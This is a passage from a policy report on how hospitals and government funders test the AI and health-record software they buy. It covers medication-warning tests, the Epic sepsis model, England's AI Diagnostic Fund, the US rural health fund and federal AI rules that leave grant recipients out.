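A laboratory that tested the product as supplied would have given it excellent marks. The brand of record system explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in hospitals' scores, so a buyer could not have avoided the problem by choosing a better-known brand. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which benefits from a finding that hospitals' choices are to blame, but other studies have also found wide variation among hospitals with the same record system. More recently, the 16 hospitals of one health system scored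 from 26 to 89 per cent, although they all used the same record software and drug database.

Hospitals often have a sensible reason for switching warnings off, because doctors who see too many start to ignore them. A system set to catch everything might therefore be less safe in practice. That makes the 94 per cent a poor target for a working hospital, but missing almost a fifth of the orders likely to kill someone is harder to defend.

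Certification did not examine these local settings, because testing every hospital's installation would have been a huge job for the laboratories. ONC required testing after installation, but Co and colleagues judge that these evaluations "were never effective". They expect even more variation from AI models inside health records.

Testing seems to have led some hospitals to improve. In 2017 Leapfrog publicly gave its best rating to hospitals that scored at least 50 per cent, so hospitals with nearly identical systems could get different ratings. Holmgren and Bates (2021), in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, compared hospitals just above and just below that cutoff. Over the next year, those that narrowly missed the best rating improved by 8.4 points more than those that narrowly earned it. The size of the effect is very uncertain,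 with a plausible range of 0.1 to 16.8 points, but it was statistically significant in 57 of the 60 versions of the analysis. The clear gains were in basic warnings, which hospitals can switch on fairly quickly, and there was no sign that unnecessary warnings increased.

All three studies included researchers from the institutions that designed the Leapfrog test, so these researchers have some stake in its reputation. Still, the test comes much closer to local validation than anything the government required in return for its payments.

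### The case for adopting first

Defenders of the programme can reply that it achieved its stated aim, which was adoption. Paper charts can't generate warnings about drug interactions, and a hospital without electronic prescribing can't take the Leapfrog test. When regulators wrote the first requirements, few hospitals had capable records and there was little infrastructure for sharing information. A strict standard in 2011 might have kept many hospitals out of the programme. Congress had also told HHS to make the requirements stricter over time, and HHS did so to some extent. Stage 2 was more demanding than Stage 1, and starting with the 2014 generation of software, laboratories tested whether products calculated quality figures correctly.

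Halamka and Tripathi call the spread of electronic records "miraculous" but think that regulators demanded too much, and that software companies spent so much effort on certification that they had little left for making their products easier to use. Adding a safety test could have made this worse, but their complaint is mainly about requirements that dictated how doctors should work, and they wanted to replace many of these with a few measures focused on outcomes. A programme could have swapped the message count for a test of dangerous prescriptions without becoming more burdensome.

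The bigger weakness in the plan to tighten requirements later was that the government paid most of the money first. A doctor who started in 2011 could collect $37,840 for the three years before Stage 2 applied, which was 87 per cent of the five-year total. HHS also postponed Stages 2 and 3 by a year each. The penalties, which had no end date in the law, gave the government some hold over recipients after the bonuses ran out. But a hospital could avoid them by meeting the same kinds of requirement, so it still had no financial reason to find out whether its warnings worked.

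### Which checks failed

Certification failed in two ways. If the government's allegations are true, eClinicalWorks passed because it could predict the test, and better test design could largely prevent that. Laboratories also tested products before hospitals changed the settings, which would have been a problem even if every company had been honest. Attestation failed because CMS paid recipients before looking at their evidence and seldom looked afterwards. That wasted money, but the poor prescribing scores have more to do with what the government asked recipients to attest to.

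The most useful check would have been a test of each installed system, which would have cost little compared with the $20.9 billion that hospitals received by 2015. If three people at each of the 5,013 eligible hospitals had spent the full six hours that Leapfrog allows for its test, at $100 an hour each, the total would have been about $9 million a year. Leapfrog's test already existed when the payments began, and hospitals could run it themselves, so the laboratories would not have had to visit thousands of sites.

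It is less clear that the payments made hospitals more careless. None of these studies compares the safety scores of hospitals that could claim the money with those of hospitals that couldn't, and a hospital spending its own money might have switched off the same warnings. But the government was in a good position to ask for a test while it was paying, and it did not do so.

Nearly 3,000 hospitals took the Leapfrog test in 2024, and recent scores average about 75 per cent. The test is also part of a set of federal safety guides for electronic records. Since 2022, CMS has required hospitals to attest each year that they have reviewed the guides, but they do not need a minimum score on the test to do so.

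## How do hospitals test AI, and what do adoption funds change?

Most predictive AI in American hospitals runs inside electronic health records that HITECH helped pay for, but hospitals have mostly bought the AI with their own money. Their practices therefore show how much testing happens without an adoption fund. About seven in ten hospitals that use predictive AI say they check all or most of their models for accuracy, and small and rural hospitals are less likely to check. The federal government is now spending $50 billion on rural health, partly to help such hospitals adopt new technology. From 28 December 2026, it will also stop requiring makers of certified record software to tell hospitals how they built and tested their predictive tools.

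### How often hospitals test

Predictive AI gives each patient a score or a category, such as the chance of being readmitted within a month. In a September 2025 data brief, ONC reported that 71 per cent of hospitals used it in 2024, up from 66 per cent in 2023. The figures come from an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the survey asked what proportion of these models the hospital had evaluated on data from its own patients or health system (local validation). Each hospital decides what counts as an evaluation.

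| Check, among hospitals using predictive AI | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 | "Don't know", 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

A better-known study by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues, published in Health Affairs in January 2025, found lower rates. Healthcare Dive reported that 61 per cent of hospitals with predictive models in the study had tested them locally for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. ONC's headline figures for 2024 are 82 and 74 per cent. Most of the gap seems to arise because the figures count different hospitals. ONC's headline figures include hospitals that tested only a few of their models, while Nong's figures, which come from the 2023 survey, are close to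 ONC's for hospitals that tested all or most of their models that year. Testing also became somewhat more common between 2023 and 2024, especially for bias.

Of the hospitals, 82 per cent had tested at least some models for accuracy and 15 per cent didn't know, which leaves only about 3 per cent that reported testing none. The person answering was usually the chief information officer, or whoever knew most about the hospital's computer systems. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the AI, any test probably had little influence on how the hospital uses it.

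The true rates may well be lower than those in the table. Only 51 per cent of hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and although ONC weighted the answers for size, ownership and region, it could not adjust for how careful a hospital is. Hospitals also did not have to support their answers with evidence. Even under HITECH, where doctors knew they could be audited, some could not document their claims. The questions that ONC reports also don't cover what the tests found, or whether a hospital ever stopped using a model because of a test.

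*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, an October 2026 study, reports that more hospitals have adopted generative tools than predictive ones. One popular generative product drafts the doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation. The survey's questions about testing concerned predictive AI, so they don't show how often hospitals check those drafts. Checking a draft takes more work than testing predictive AI, because somebody has to compare it with the recording and look for invented or missing statements, much as Boulder's police did with their AI-assisted reports.

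### Which hospitals test

Hospitals with more money and staff test their AI more. Nong and colleagues found that local testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those in a larger health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. In ONC's 2024 data, medium and large hospitals, urban hospitals and members of health systems were also more likely to report checks for accuracy and bias.

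These are also the hospitals that use AI most. In 2024, 86 per cent of hospitals in a multi-hospital system used predictive AI, compared with 37 per cent of independent ones. Among critical access hospitals, which are very small and usually remote, 50 per cent used it. So many of the hospitals least able to test AI have not been using it. A fund that pays them to adopt it could lower the national testing rate even if no hospital became more careless.

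Hospitals that built their own models were also more likely to test models than those that relied on the company supplying their record system. In 2024, 80 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI used models from that company, and 50 per cent used some they had built themselves (many did both). A hospital that builds a model already has the data and employs people who can test it, so testing takes little extra work. Hospitals may assume that the company has already tested the models in its record software.

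According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that hospitals skip testing for reasons including cost, a lack of technical skill, underestimating the possible harm and having no financial reason to test. Any of these can apply without an earmarked fund. A hospital that pays full price for a model can still find testing too expensive, especially if the model came with software it had already bought and patients bear most of the harm from a bad model.

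### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, a large American health records software company, supplies a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record and can alert staff. It became one of the most widely used sepsis warning systems in the United States. Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the model was proprietary, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders published a large test.

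Researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021. They ran the model on the records of adults admitted to the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. About 7 per cent of the stays involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

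The number of alerts a nurse sees depends on the score that triggers one, so it can't be worked out from the AUC alone. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 18 per cent of hospital stays and caught 33 per cent of the sepsis cases. Random alerts at the same rate would have caught 18 per cent, so the model was better than chance but still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12 per cent, which means about seven in eight alerts were false.

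One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's figures were not necessarily wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals assign in order to get paid. These codes are a poor guide to when the illness began, and timing is what matters most for a warning. A model can score well by flagging patients whom doctors are already treating for an infection, without helping anybody. Testing the model on more encounters would not have fixed this weakness, but a buyer could have spotted it by asking how Epic had defined a correct answer.

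Michigan's result does not apply everywhere either. Researchers from three universities later studied more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals and found that the model's performance varied between them. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A good warning would be especially useful at these hospitals.

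Epic overhauled the model in 2022. It changed the definition of sepsis and began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, so the 2021 figures are a poor guide to the current version. Local training should make the model fit each hospital better, but hospitals no longer share a single model that one university can test for all of them, so each would have to validate its own.

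### England pays hospitals to adopt

In 2023 NHS England, which runs England's health service, launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which earmarked £21 million to help hospitals buy AI tools that analyse chest X-rays and scans, mainly to find lung cancer sooner. The money went to 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts, an average of about £318,000 per trust covered.

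NICE, the body that advises the health service on which treatments and technologies to use, identified gaps in the research on AI for chest X-rays. NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* says that the health service was working with the National Institute for Health and Care Research to evaluate the tools in use and help fill those gaps. Buying an unproven technology while evaluating it is reasonable, provided that the evaluation can still influence whether hospitals keep it.

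From March to September 2024, an independent team studied the first stage, examining how ten of the networks and six trusts had bought the tools and prepared to use them (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025, *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*). Contracting took four to ten months longer than planned, according to Digital Health's *It’s harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025). In June 2025, well over a year after the contracts should have been complete, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools on patients.

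The evaluators recommended allowing more time for buying and preparation, or adding staff to speed them up. They also called for simpler approval processes, better data systems and dedicated experts. Some of the delay was probably useful, since hospitals may have been asking sensible questions about safety and patient data. But a trust could spend ten months on a contract and still not know how accurately the software finds cancers on its own X-rays.

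This first study could show very little about patients because too few trusts had started using the tools. It left the effects on care, patients' health and costs to a second phase, which gathered new evidence from hospitals, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics*. The fund did make two comparisons possible. Researchers could compare the funded trusts with the other 58, which received no money from it, and the trusts that started early with those that started late. Neither comparison is as good as one between randomly assigned groups. A trust that struggles to install software may also struggle to treat patients quickly, so comparing early starters with late ones could make the AI look more effective than it is.

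The NHS had earlier taken a different approach with the AI in Health and Care Award, launched in 2020. The award supported products at four stages, from early feasibility studies to first adoption by hospitals. Independent teams evaluated the products in the final stage as hospitals began to use them, and companies that won money at that stage knew this would happen.

| | AI in Health and Care Award | AI Diagnostic Fund |
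|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Develop and test promising products | Get AI into use for chest diagnosis |
| Who chose the product | National competition among applicants | Each imaging network |
| What evaluators studied | Individual products in the final stage | The programme across networks and trusts |
| Most useful to | A hospital considering that product | Officials planning another roll-out |

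The award's design is better for learning whether a particular tool works. But evaluating products one at a time is slow, so the results may be out of date when they appear. The Diagnostic Fund reached more than half of England's acute trusts through a single programme, and its evaluators learned why installation takes so long, a lesson that applies to almost any product. If the fund had made the networks start in a random order, it could also have measured the effect on patients. But with delays of up to ten months, the actual order might have been very different from the random one.

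### Fifty billion dollars for rural health

The American programme is far larger and less focused on AI. Congress created the Rural Health Transformation Program in 2025 to give states $50 billion over five years. Each state must spend its share on at least three of the purposes listed in the law. One of the listed purposes is training and technical help for adopting remote monitoring, robotics and artificial intelligence. A state could recruit nurses instead, so the programme, like JAG, is not strictly an earmarked technology fund.

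The Rural Health Transformation fund still encourages states to buy technology. Half of the money goes to the states in equal shares of about $100 million a year, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Rural Health Transformation Fund Application Process Opens*. CMS, which also paid out the HITECH money, divides the rest partly by scoring each state's plans and policies. Its funding notice, *Rural Health Transformation Program*, lists remote care, data systems and technology for patients among the scored subjects. It also limits states to spending 5 per cent of their money on replacing record systems that already had certification under the earlier HITECH programme.

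The equal shares favour states with few rural residents. Second-year awards range from less than $100 per rural resident in twelve states to more than $500 in eight, according to KFF's *Second-Year Rural Health Fund Awards Per Rural Resident Continue to Vary Widely* (2026). A state at the top of that range is more likely to have money left after meeting its urgent needs and to spend it on things it wants less, which would probably get the weakest scrutiny.

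States have had to move quickly. Their applications were due on 5 November 2025, and the West Virginia Governor's Office (2025) advised in its summary of the notice that consultation "should be balanced with speed". The second year's money then came late. *Trump Administration Delays Awards Slated To Improve Rural America's Health* (Tribble, Zionts and Sable-Smith, 2026) reported that state leaders still didn't know at the start of November 2026 how much they would get. CMS announced $10 billion for all 50 states on 9 November. Eleven days later, 18 Democrats in Congress complained in a letter of an "alarming lack of public transparency" (Tribble, 2026, *Democrats Demand Answers From Oz After Delay in $50B Rural Health Awards*).

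A state's plan must include at least four outcomes, one of which the state has to measure for individual counties or communities. With those local results, a state could compare places that received a tool with places that did not. But according to McGuireWoods Consulting, the notice's examples of suitable measures include "use of technology" as well as access to care and health outcomes. A state could therefore report the number of hospitals using AI as one of its four outcomes. That would repeat the mistake HHS made with electronic records when it tracked how many doctors had received a payment.

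CMS has much more power over these states than it had under HITECH over doctors, who could collect most of their money before the requirements became stricter. It rescores states every year against the progress they promised, and second-year awards depended partly on how states had carried out their plans, according to *Trump administration announces $10B in awards* (Gleeson, 2026). CMS can also withhold, cut or recover money if a state breaks the rules or fails to make "satisfactory progress", or if the funding is no longer "in the government's best interest". KFF's *A Closer Look at the $50 Billion Rural Health Transformation Program* explains that the law does not allow anyone to appeal these decisions in court.

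So far CMS seems to be using this power for other purposes. According to West Virginia's summary, a state may have to return money if it has not enacted most of its promised policies by the end of 2027, such as joining agreements on professional licences and limiting what people can buy with food benefits. These policies have nothing to do with whether a hospital's software works. Tribble and Zionts (2026) report in *Backed by Threat of Clawbacks, Feds Wield Tight Grip* that federal officials control where and how states spend the money. With that control, they could ask for a local test of any AI tool before a state pays for it.

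The threat of losing money might also make evaluations less honest. Suppose a state pays for a sepsis model in 30 rural hospitals and finds that it misses most cases. Other states would benefit from hearing this, but the state might fear that CMS would treat the result as a lack of satisfactory progress, whereas a state that never tested the model could report 30 successful installations. CMS could remove this problem by saying in advance that a competent test counts as progress even if the result is disappointing.

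Few rural hospitals could run such a test alone, even with the money. A hypothetical hospital with 25 beds, 1,000 admissions a year and sepsis in 7 per cent of them would see 70 cases a year. If the model caught a third of those cases, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The hospital could tell that the model was much worse than advertised, but could not reliably distinguish it from a slightly better one. Ten such hospitals testing together would have 700 cases and a margin of less than 4 points. A state could organise a shared test.

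### What software companies have to disclose

Hospitals that couldn't test a model could at least read about how the company tested it. Ropes & Gray's *HHS ONC Finalizes Rule with New Requirements for Use of AI* (2023) describes HTI-1, a rule ONC issued in December 2023 that covered AI in certified health software. From January 2025, a company whose certified software included a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, lists who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, how the company validated it and how well it performed. People called this information a "model card" or a nutrition label. Companies also had to manage the tool's risks.

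The rule set no minimum accuracy, so a company could sell a poor model as long as it described the model properly. Such a label might still have helped the hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model, because a careful reader could have asked why the validation relied on billing codes.

ONC has now abolished the requirement. It had proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven more, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule, HTI-5, removed only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). But ONC still removed the model cards and the duty to manage risks, as it had proposed. The rule appeared on 28 October 2026 and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

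ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the work discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for a federal rule against discrimination. The first point is probably true, since a doctor on a night shift will not stop to read about training data. But a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed the change, and some replied that the cards were for the people who choose and oversee a hospital's software. In ONC's own survey, 66 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI said that a dedicated committee or task force was responsible for evaluating it. Nonalgorithmic adds that many tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's review.

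HHS estimates that the rule will save $1.55 billion, the present value of $108.1 million a year in perpetuity, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The estimate covers the whole rule, so the model cards account for only part of the savings. HHS also expects no new continuing compliance costs for software companies. But each hospital that wants the model card information will now have to ask for it separately, and companies may answer the same questions hundreds of times in different formats.

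Hospitals can also test a tool by checking their own records of how often staff overrule it. Medicare is running a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that EFF obtained through a lawsuit show that in Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and that the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians had approved about 58 per cent of the requests that the AI had not. The AI may not have been wrong each time, since the reviewers could have been too generous, but a hospital could run this kind of check cheaply every month.

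Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large health system can probably insist on that, but a 25-bed rural hospital has little bargaining power over a national software company. A state using its federal money to buy for dozens of hospitals at once would have much more.

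## Do federal rules on testing AI apply to grant recipients?

No government-wide rule requires grant recipients to test the AI they buy with federal money. Federal agencies must test AI before they use it for decisions that affect people's rights or safety, but this requirement does not cover the states, police departments and hospitals they fund. An agency can write its own testing requirement into a competitive grant, but few do. Of the more than 40,000 funding notices in one study, only nine set explicit conditions on AI.

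### What federal agencies must do

The duty to test comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo usually called M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management for the president, issued it in April 2025 and gave agencies a year to comply. The strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's civil rights, safety or access to housing. AI can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, and they include most of the tools described so far.

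| Tool | Use that OMB presumes to be high-impact |
|---|---|
| Gunshot detectors, gun-detection software | Detecting weapons or violent activity |
| PredPol, Shreveport's predictive maps | Forecasting crime |
| Licence-plate readers | Tracking vehicles over time in public spaces |
| San Diego's facial recognition | Biometric identification |
| Epic's sepsis model, AI for chest X-rays | Diagnosing patients or assessing their risk |

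(The points system in Los Angeles's Operation LASER would probably have escaped, because OMB does not count software that only follows rules written by people as AI.)

If a federal police force wanted to buy the hypothetical gunshot detector, it would have to run tests that reflect the results it expects in real use before relying on the detector. If the vendor refused to share the software's code, the force could still play its own recordings to the detector and see which ones it flags, or send the recordings to the vendor and ask for the results.

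The force would also have to write an impact assessment that states the detector's purpose and compares its expected benefits with the existing process, in this case waiting for a resident to phone. The assessment also covers the data behind the software, the costs, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the dates when the force will reassess the tool. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

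Once officers are using the detector, the force has to keep monitoring it, partly to catch changes in the software or its surroundings. The second-year update that made the invented detector more sensitive would probably count as a "significant modification" and require a reassessment. A force that skipped these steps would have to stop using the detector.

These requirements still fall short of a rigorous evaluation. The federal force would not need a comparison group, the independent reviewer can be a colleague, and OMB sets no minimum accuracy. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks or seriously impede critical work, although the agency normally has to publish a summary of each waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them. Even so, the federal force would have to do more to test whether its detector works than Mesa,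 Arizona, will have to under its COPS Office grant.

M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Biden administration memo that was stricter in some ways. Under the 2024 memo, agencies could use an AI tool only if they showed through testing that it would achieve its expected benefits. They also had to run a new real-world test at least once a year, whereas M-25-21 lets them set the schedule. The Federation of American Scientists describes the newer approach as more flexible and more dependent on each agency.

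### Why the memos leave out grants

Both memos cover AI that an agency uses itself or that someone else uses on its behalf. The rules apply to a contractor that runs a fraud-detection model for a federal agency, but not to a city that buys a gunshot detector with a federal grant, because the city uses the detector for its own purposes.

A few people who commented on OMB's draft memo on agencies' use of AI asked it to cover state and local governments that run federally funded programmes, including by adding conditions to grants. OMB replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that grants were outside the memo's scope because the laws and executive order behind it concerned agencies' own use of AI. As a compromise, OMB added a footnote encouraging agencies to consider the memo's practices when they set criteria for grants.

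The legal argument is reasonable, but the White House was willing to put conditions on grants elsewhere. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Dan Bateyko and Karen Levy of Cornell University (2025) point out that a biosecurity policy under the same executive order did apply to grant funding. They also read 22 agencies' plans for complying with the 2024 memo, looking for signs that agencies had followed OMB's encouragement, and found only two passing mentions of grants. They did find one grant programme that seemed to have done so. In January 2025, the National Institute of Justice required applicants who wanted to study AI in criminal justice to identify the risks to safety and rights.

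The 2025 memo dropped even the encouragement. It doesn't mention grants, and a footnote confirms that it governs "only agencies' own use of AI".

### The unfinished rewrite of the grant rules

The general rules for federal grants could have filled this gap, and OMB is trying to rewrite them. In May 2026, OMB and 41 other agencies and departments published the proposed rule, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026).

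The proposal matters for AI partly because it would change OMB's power over grant recipients. At present, OMB writes guidance on grants, and each agency has to adopt it through its own rulemaking before it binds recipients. Under the proposal, OMB would issue a regulation, and later changes to it would apply to recipients without further rulemaking by the agencies. The Congressional Research Service (2026) calls this a potentially structural change whose exact extent is unclear. If it works as described, a future OMB could amend one regulation to require every recipient to test high-impact AI, or to remove that requirement.

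Most of the public dispute has been about political control. The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) argues that the rule would politicise how recipients are chosen and how grants are cancelled.

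OMB had intended to finish the rule by 1 October, but the stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September barred it from doing so through 11 December (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). The old grant rules therefore still applied in early December 2026, and any requirement to test AI had to come from Congress or from the agency running a particular programme.

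### What agencies put in their funding notices

Bateyko and Levy examined whether agencies were setting such requirements programme by programme. They collected 40,514 funding notices posted between 2009 and 2024 on Grants.gov, the government's website for grant opportunities. The notices covered competitive grants and similar awards from agencies outside defence and intelligence. They searched the text for 13 terms from OMB's memos, such as "machine learning" and "generative AI", and found 633 matches. They read these and discarded irrelevant ones, such as notices that mentioned machine learning only in a standard appendix, which left 407.

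| How the notice involves AI | Notices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a subject of research | 124 | AI for traffic management |
| AI as a suggested tool | 109 | Machine learning to identify spina bifida |
| AI education and careers | 108 | Apprenticeships in AI jobs |
| Building or using an AI tool | 60 | Algorithms that locate protected species |
| AI-related business partnerships | 6 | Work with technology companies on natural disasters |

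Of the 407 notices, 25 involved settings similar to those on OMB's high-impact list. In 2016, for instance, the National Institute of Justice offered money for using AI to predict which people on probation or parole would reoffend. Other notices concerned the progress of students with disabilities and the identification of people at higher risk of HIV. Bateyko and Levy caution that a notice contains too little information to show whether a particular use would be high-impact.

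Only nine funding opportunities set explicit conditions on AI, and some of these conditions were requests for information. The Department of Energy asked applicants to describe their AI methods and name the people responsible. The Department of Health and Human Services asked applicants to show familiarity with the principles of safe and responsible AI, which they could probably do in a well-written paragraph.

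Other conditions discouraged or banned AI. The Library of Congress barred recipients from using generative AI to produce educational materials, though they could use it to check spelling. An Environmental Protection Agency programme on treating water pollution would not fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning. A State Department human rights bureau at first warned that AI projects were rarely competitive, and later ruled them out unless they had a clear strategic use for human rights.

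The closest thing to a testing requirement came from a 2018 National Institute of Justice programme to develop AI tools against human trafficking. Recipients had to hand over their prototypes at the end of the award so that a third party could audit them. None of the conditions that Bateyko and Levy describe required recipients to check a tool's accuracy on their own data before using it.

The figure of nine out of 407 overstates how careless agencies were, because many of the notices did not need such conditions. A grant for AI apprenticeships, for example, does not require a validation study. A fairer comparison is with the 169 notices that paid for building or using an AI tool or suggested AI as a way to meet a programme's goals. Even if all nine sets of conditions were in that group, about 95 per cent of those notices would have had none.

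### Encouragement outside the formal criteria

Agencies were much more willing to recommend AI than to restrict it. In the 109 notices that suggested AI as a tool, they called it an "area of opportunity" or an "attractive alternative", usually in the programme description rather than the judging criteria. Some agencies recommended AI because it had worked on the same kind of problem. Others cited successes in different fields, which is weak evidence for a tool that may depend heavily on local data.

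An agency that only suggests an interest in machine learning can still affect who wins a grant. Reviewers often award points for understanding or advancing the programme's goals, so applicants have a good reason to propose machine learning but may have no similar reason to propose a test of it. The effect resembles that of an earmark, although the recipient remains free to spend the money on something else.

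These suggestions are also hard to find afterwards. Only 68 of the 407 notices, or 17 per cent, had an AI term in their summary on Grants.gov. Bateyko and Levy then checked federal spending records for 2024 and found no AI terms for about a third of the programmes involved. Some recipients may not have used AI, but the records are often too short to tell, a problem the Justice Department also had with predictive policing.

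The 407 notices are also an undercount, because agencies do not have to upload the full text of a notice to Grants.gov, and many only post a link to their own website. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, two of the largest research funders, are missing altogether. Their absence matters less for the purchase of finished tools, since they mostly pay for research. The missing notices could have had more or fewer conditions.

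The researchers also counted a condition only if the agency had made clear that it applied to AI. A programme that required an independent evaluation of every project, whatever technology it used, would not have been among the nine. The Smart Policing Initiative shows that such a requirement can lead to real tests. The notices also describe only what an agency asked for before it chose the winners, not what recipients bought, whether they tested it or what the agency added to the final award.

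### Cameras in public housing

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) gave public housing officials money to reduce crime without setting conditions on AI, and some of them bought security cameras. In May 2023 the Washington Post reported that officials were using such cameras to watch residents. According to Bateyko and Levy, officials used facial recognition to track tenants and searched video for lease violations that could justify evictions.

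Members of Congress demanded that HUD intervene. HUD replied that the housing officials had broken no rules, because the grant did not prohibit facial recognition or other uses of the cameras. HUD's public spending records did not mention cameras or facial recognition, so an outsider could not have discovered the problem from them.

HUD then banned automated surveillance in future grants. The ban could do little about cameras that officials had already bought, because agencies can rarely add rules once funding has begun. The wording of the original notice therefore matters a great deal.

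An accuracy test would not have protected the tenants from all of this, because a video of someone breaking a lease can be perfectly accurate. Rules like those in M-25-21 might have helped more. If HUD had run the cameras itself under such rules, using facial recognition as a main basis for evictions would probably have counted as high-impact, because it affects access to housing. HUD would have had to state the system's purpose and its effects on privacy in advance. Shifting from catching criminals to monitoring tenants would also have changed that purpose, which can require a new assessment.

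The ban was easier to write than a testing requirement and is probably easier to enforce. The COPS Office takes the same approach by refusing to pay for facial recognition. But a funder can only ban uses it anticipates, and any benefits the technology might have had are lost.

### Are there good reasons to exempt grants?

Grant recipients are exempt partly because they are supposed to be independent. Federal officials are responsible for how they use the software their agency buys, but when the agency gives money to a city, the city's elected leaders answer to residents for what the police do with it. Some critics also think agencies overstep their authority when they add requirements that Congress did not write.

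Local independence is a better reason to let recipients choose their tools than to let them skip the tests. Federal grants already come with many conditions, including a government-wide ban on buying certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment. A city that has to test a gunshot detector can still decide to buy it. Local leaders in Seattle and Oakland also exercised little of the responsibility they are supposed to have under this argument. Independence matters more for formula grants, where Congress would probably have to add a testing requirement itself.

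Paperwork is a more serious concern. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on transport grants warned that having to certify compliance can delay applicants or keep them out. The burden is also heavier for small grants. An impact assessment that took 80 hours of staff time at $60 an hour would cost $4,800, which is about 1 per cent of Mesa's $431,000 grant but a fifth of the $24,000 for the sheriff in Logan County, Kansas. Small departments might stop applying. However, OMB has limited the burden on federal agencies by reserving the strictest rules for high-impact AI. A funder could do the same and also exempt small purchases such as Logan County's.

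The third objection is that funding agencies may lack the expertise to judge the tests. The State Department excluded AI projects from one programme partly because it had nobody who could assess them. *Blank Checks for Black Boxes*, a Federation of American Scientists memo calling for AI rules in competitive grants, acknowledges that application reviewers are often not AI experts and that audits of recipients mostly look for fraud and financial mistakes. It adds that agencies "almost never" withhold money from recipients who break the substantive requirements of a grant.

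Funders can also design bad tests themselves. The National Institute of Justice ran a contest to predict which people would reoffend, and researchers complained that its scoring rewarded trivial solutions that could not work in practice.

If nobody at the agency can read a validation report, a testing requirement could become another attestation that nobody checks, as happened with electronic health records. That would add costs but very little scrutiny. Many recipients, however, have even less expertise than the agencies. M-25-21 requires every federal agency to have a chief AI officer, while a small police department is unlikely to have anyone comparable.

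The agencies will also have more test results to share as they comply with the memo for their own AI. OMB already tells them to reuse assessments of AI performance within the government. If a federal police force has tested a gunshot detector, it could often give the results to cities that want to buy the same detector with a grant. Each city would then only have to do the local validation.

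## How do governments check the AI they buy, and which purchases escape the checks?

When a government checks an AI tool before paying for it, it usually does so through its ordinary purchasing procedure. The buyer could require a test at several points in that procedure. But how much of the procedure applies often depends on the price, so free and cheap AI can reach public employees without review. A grant lowers the recipient's share of the price but not the price itself, so a grant-funded tool is less likely to escape review this way.

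### From a stated need to renewal

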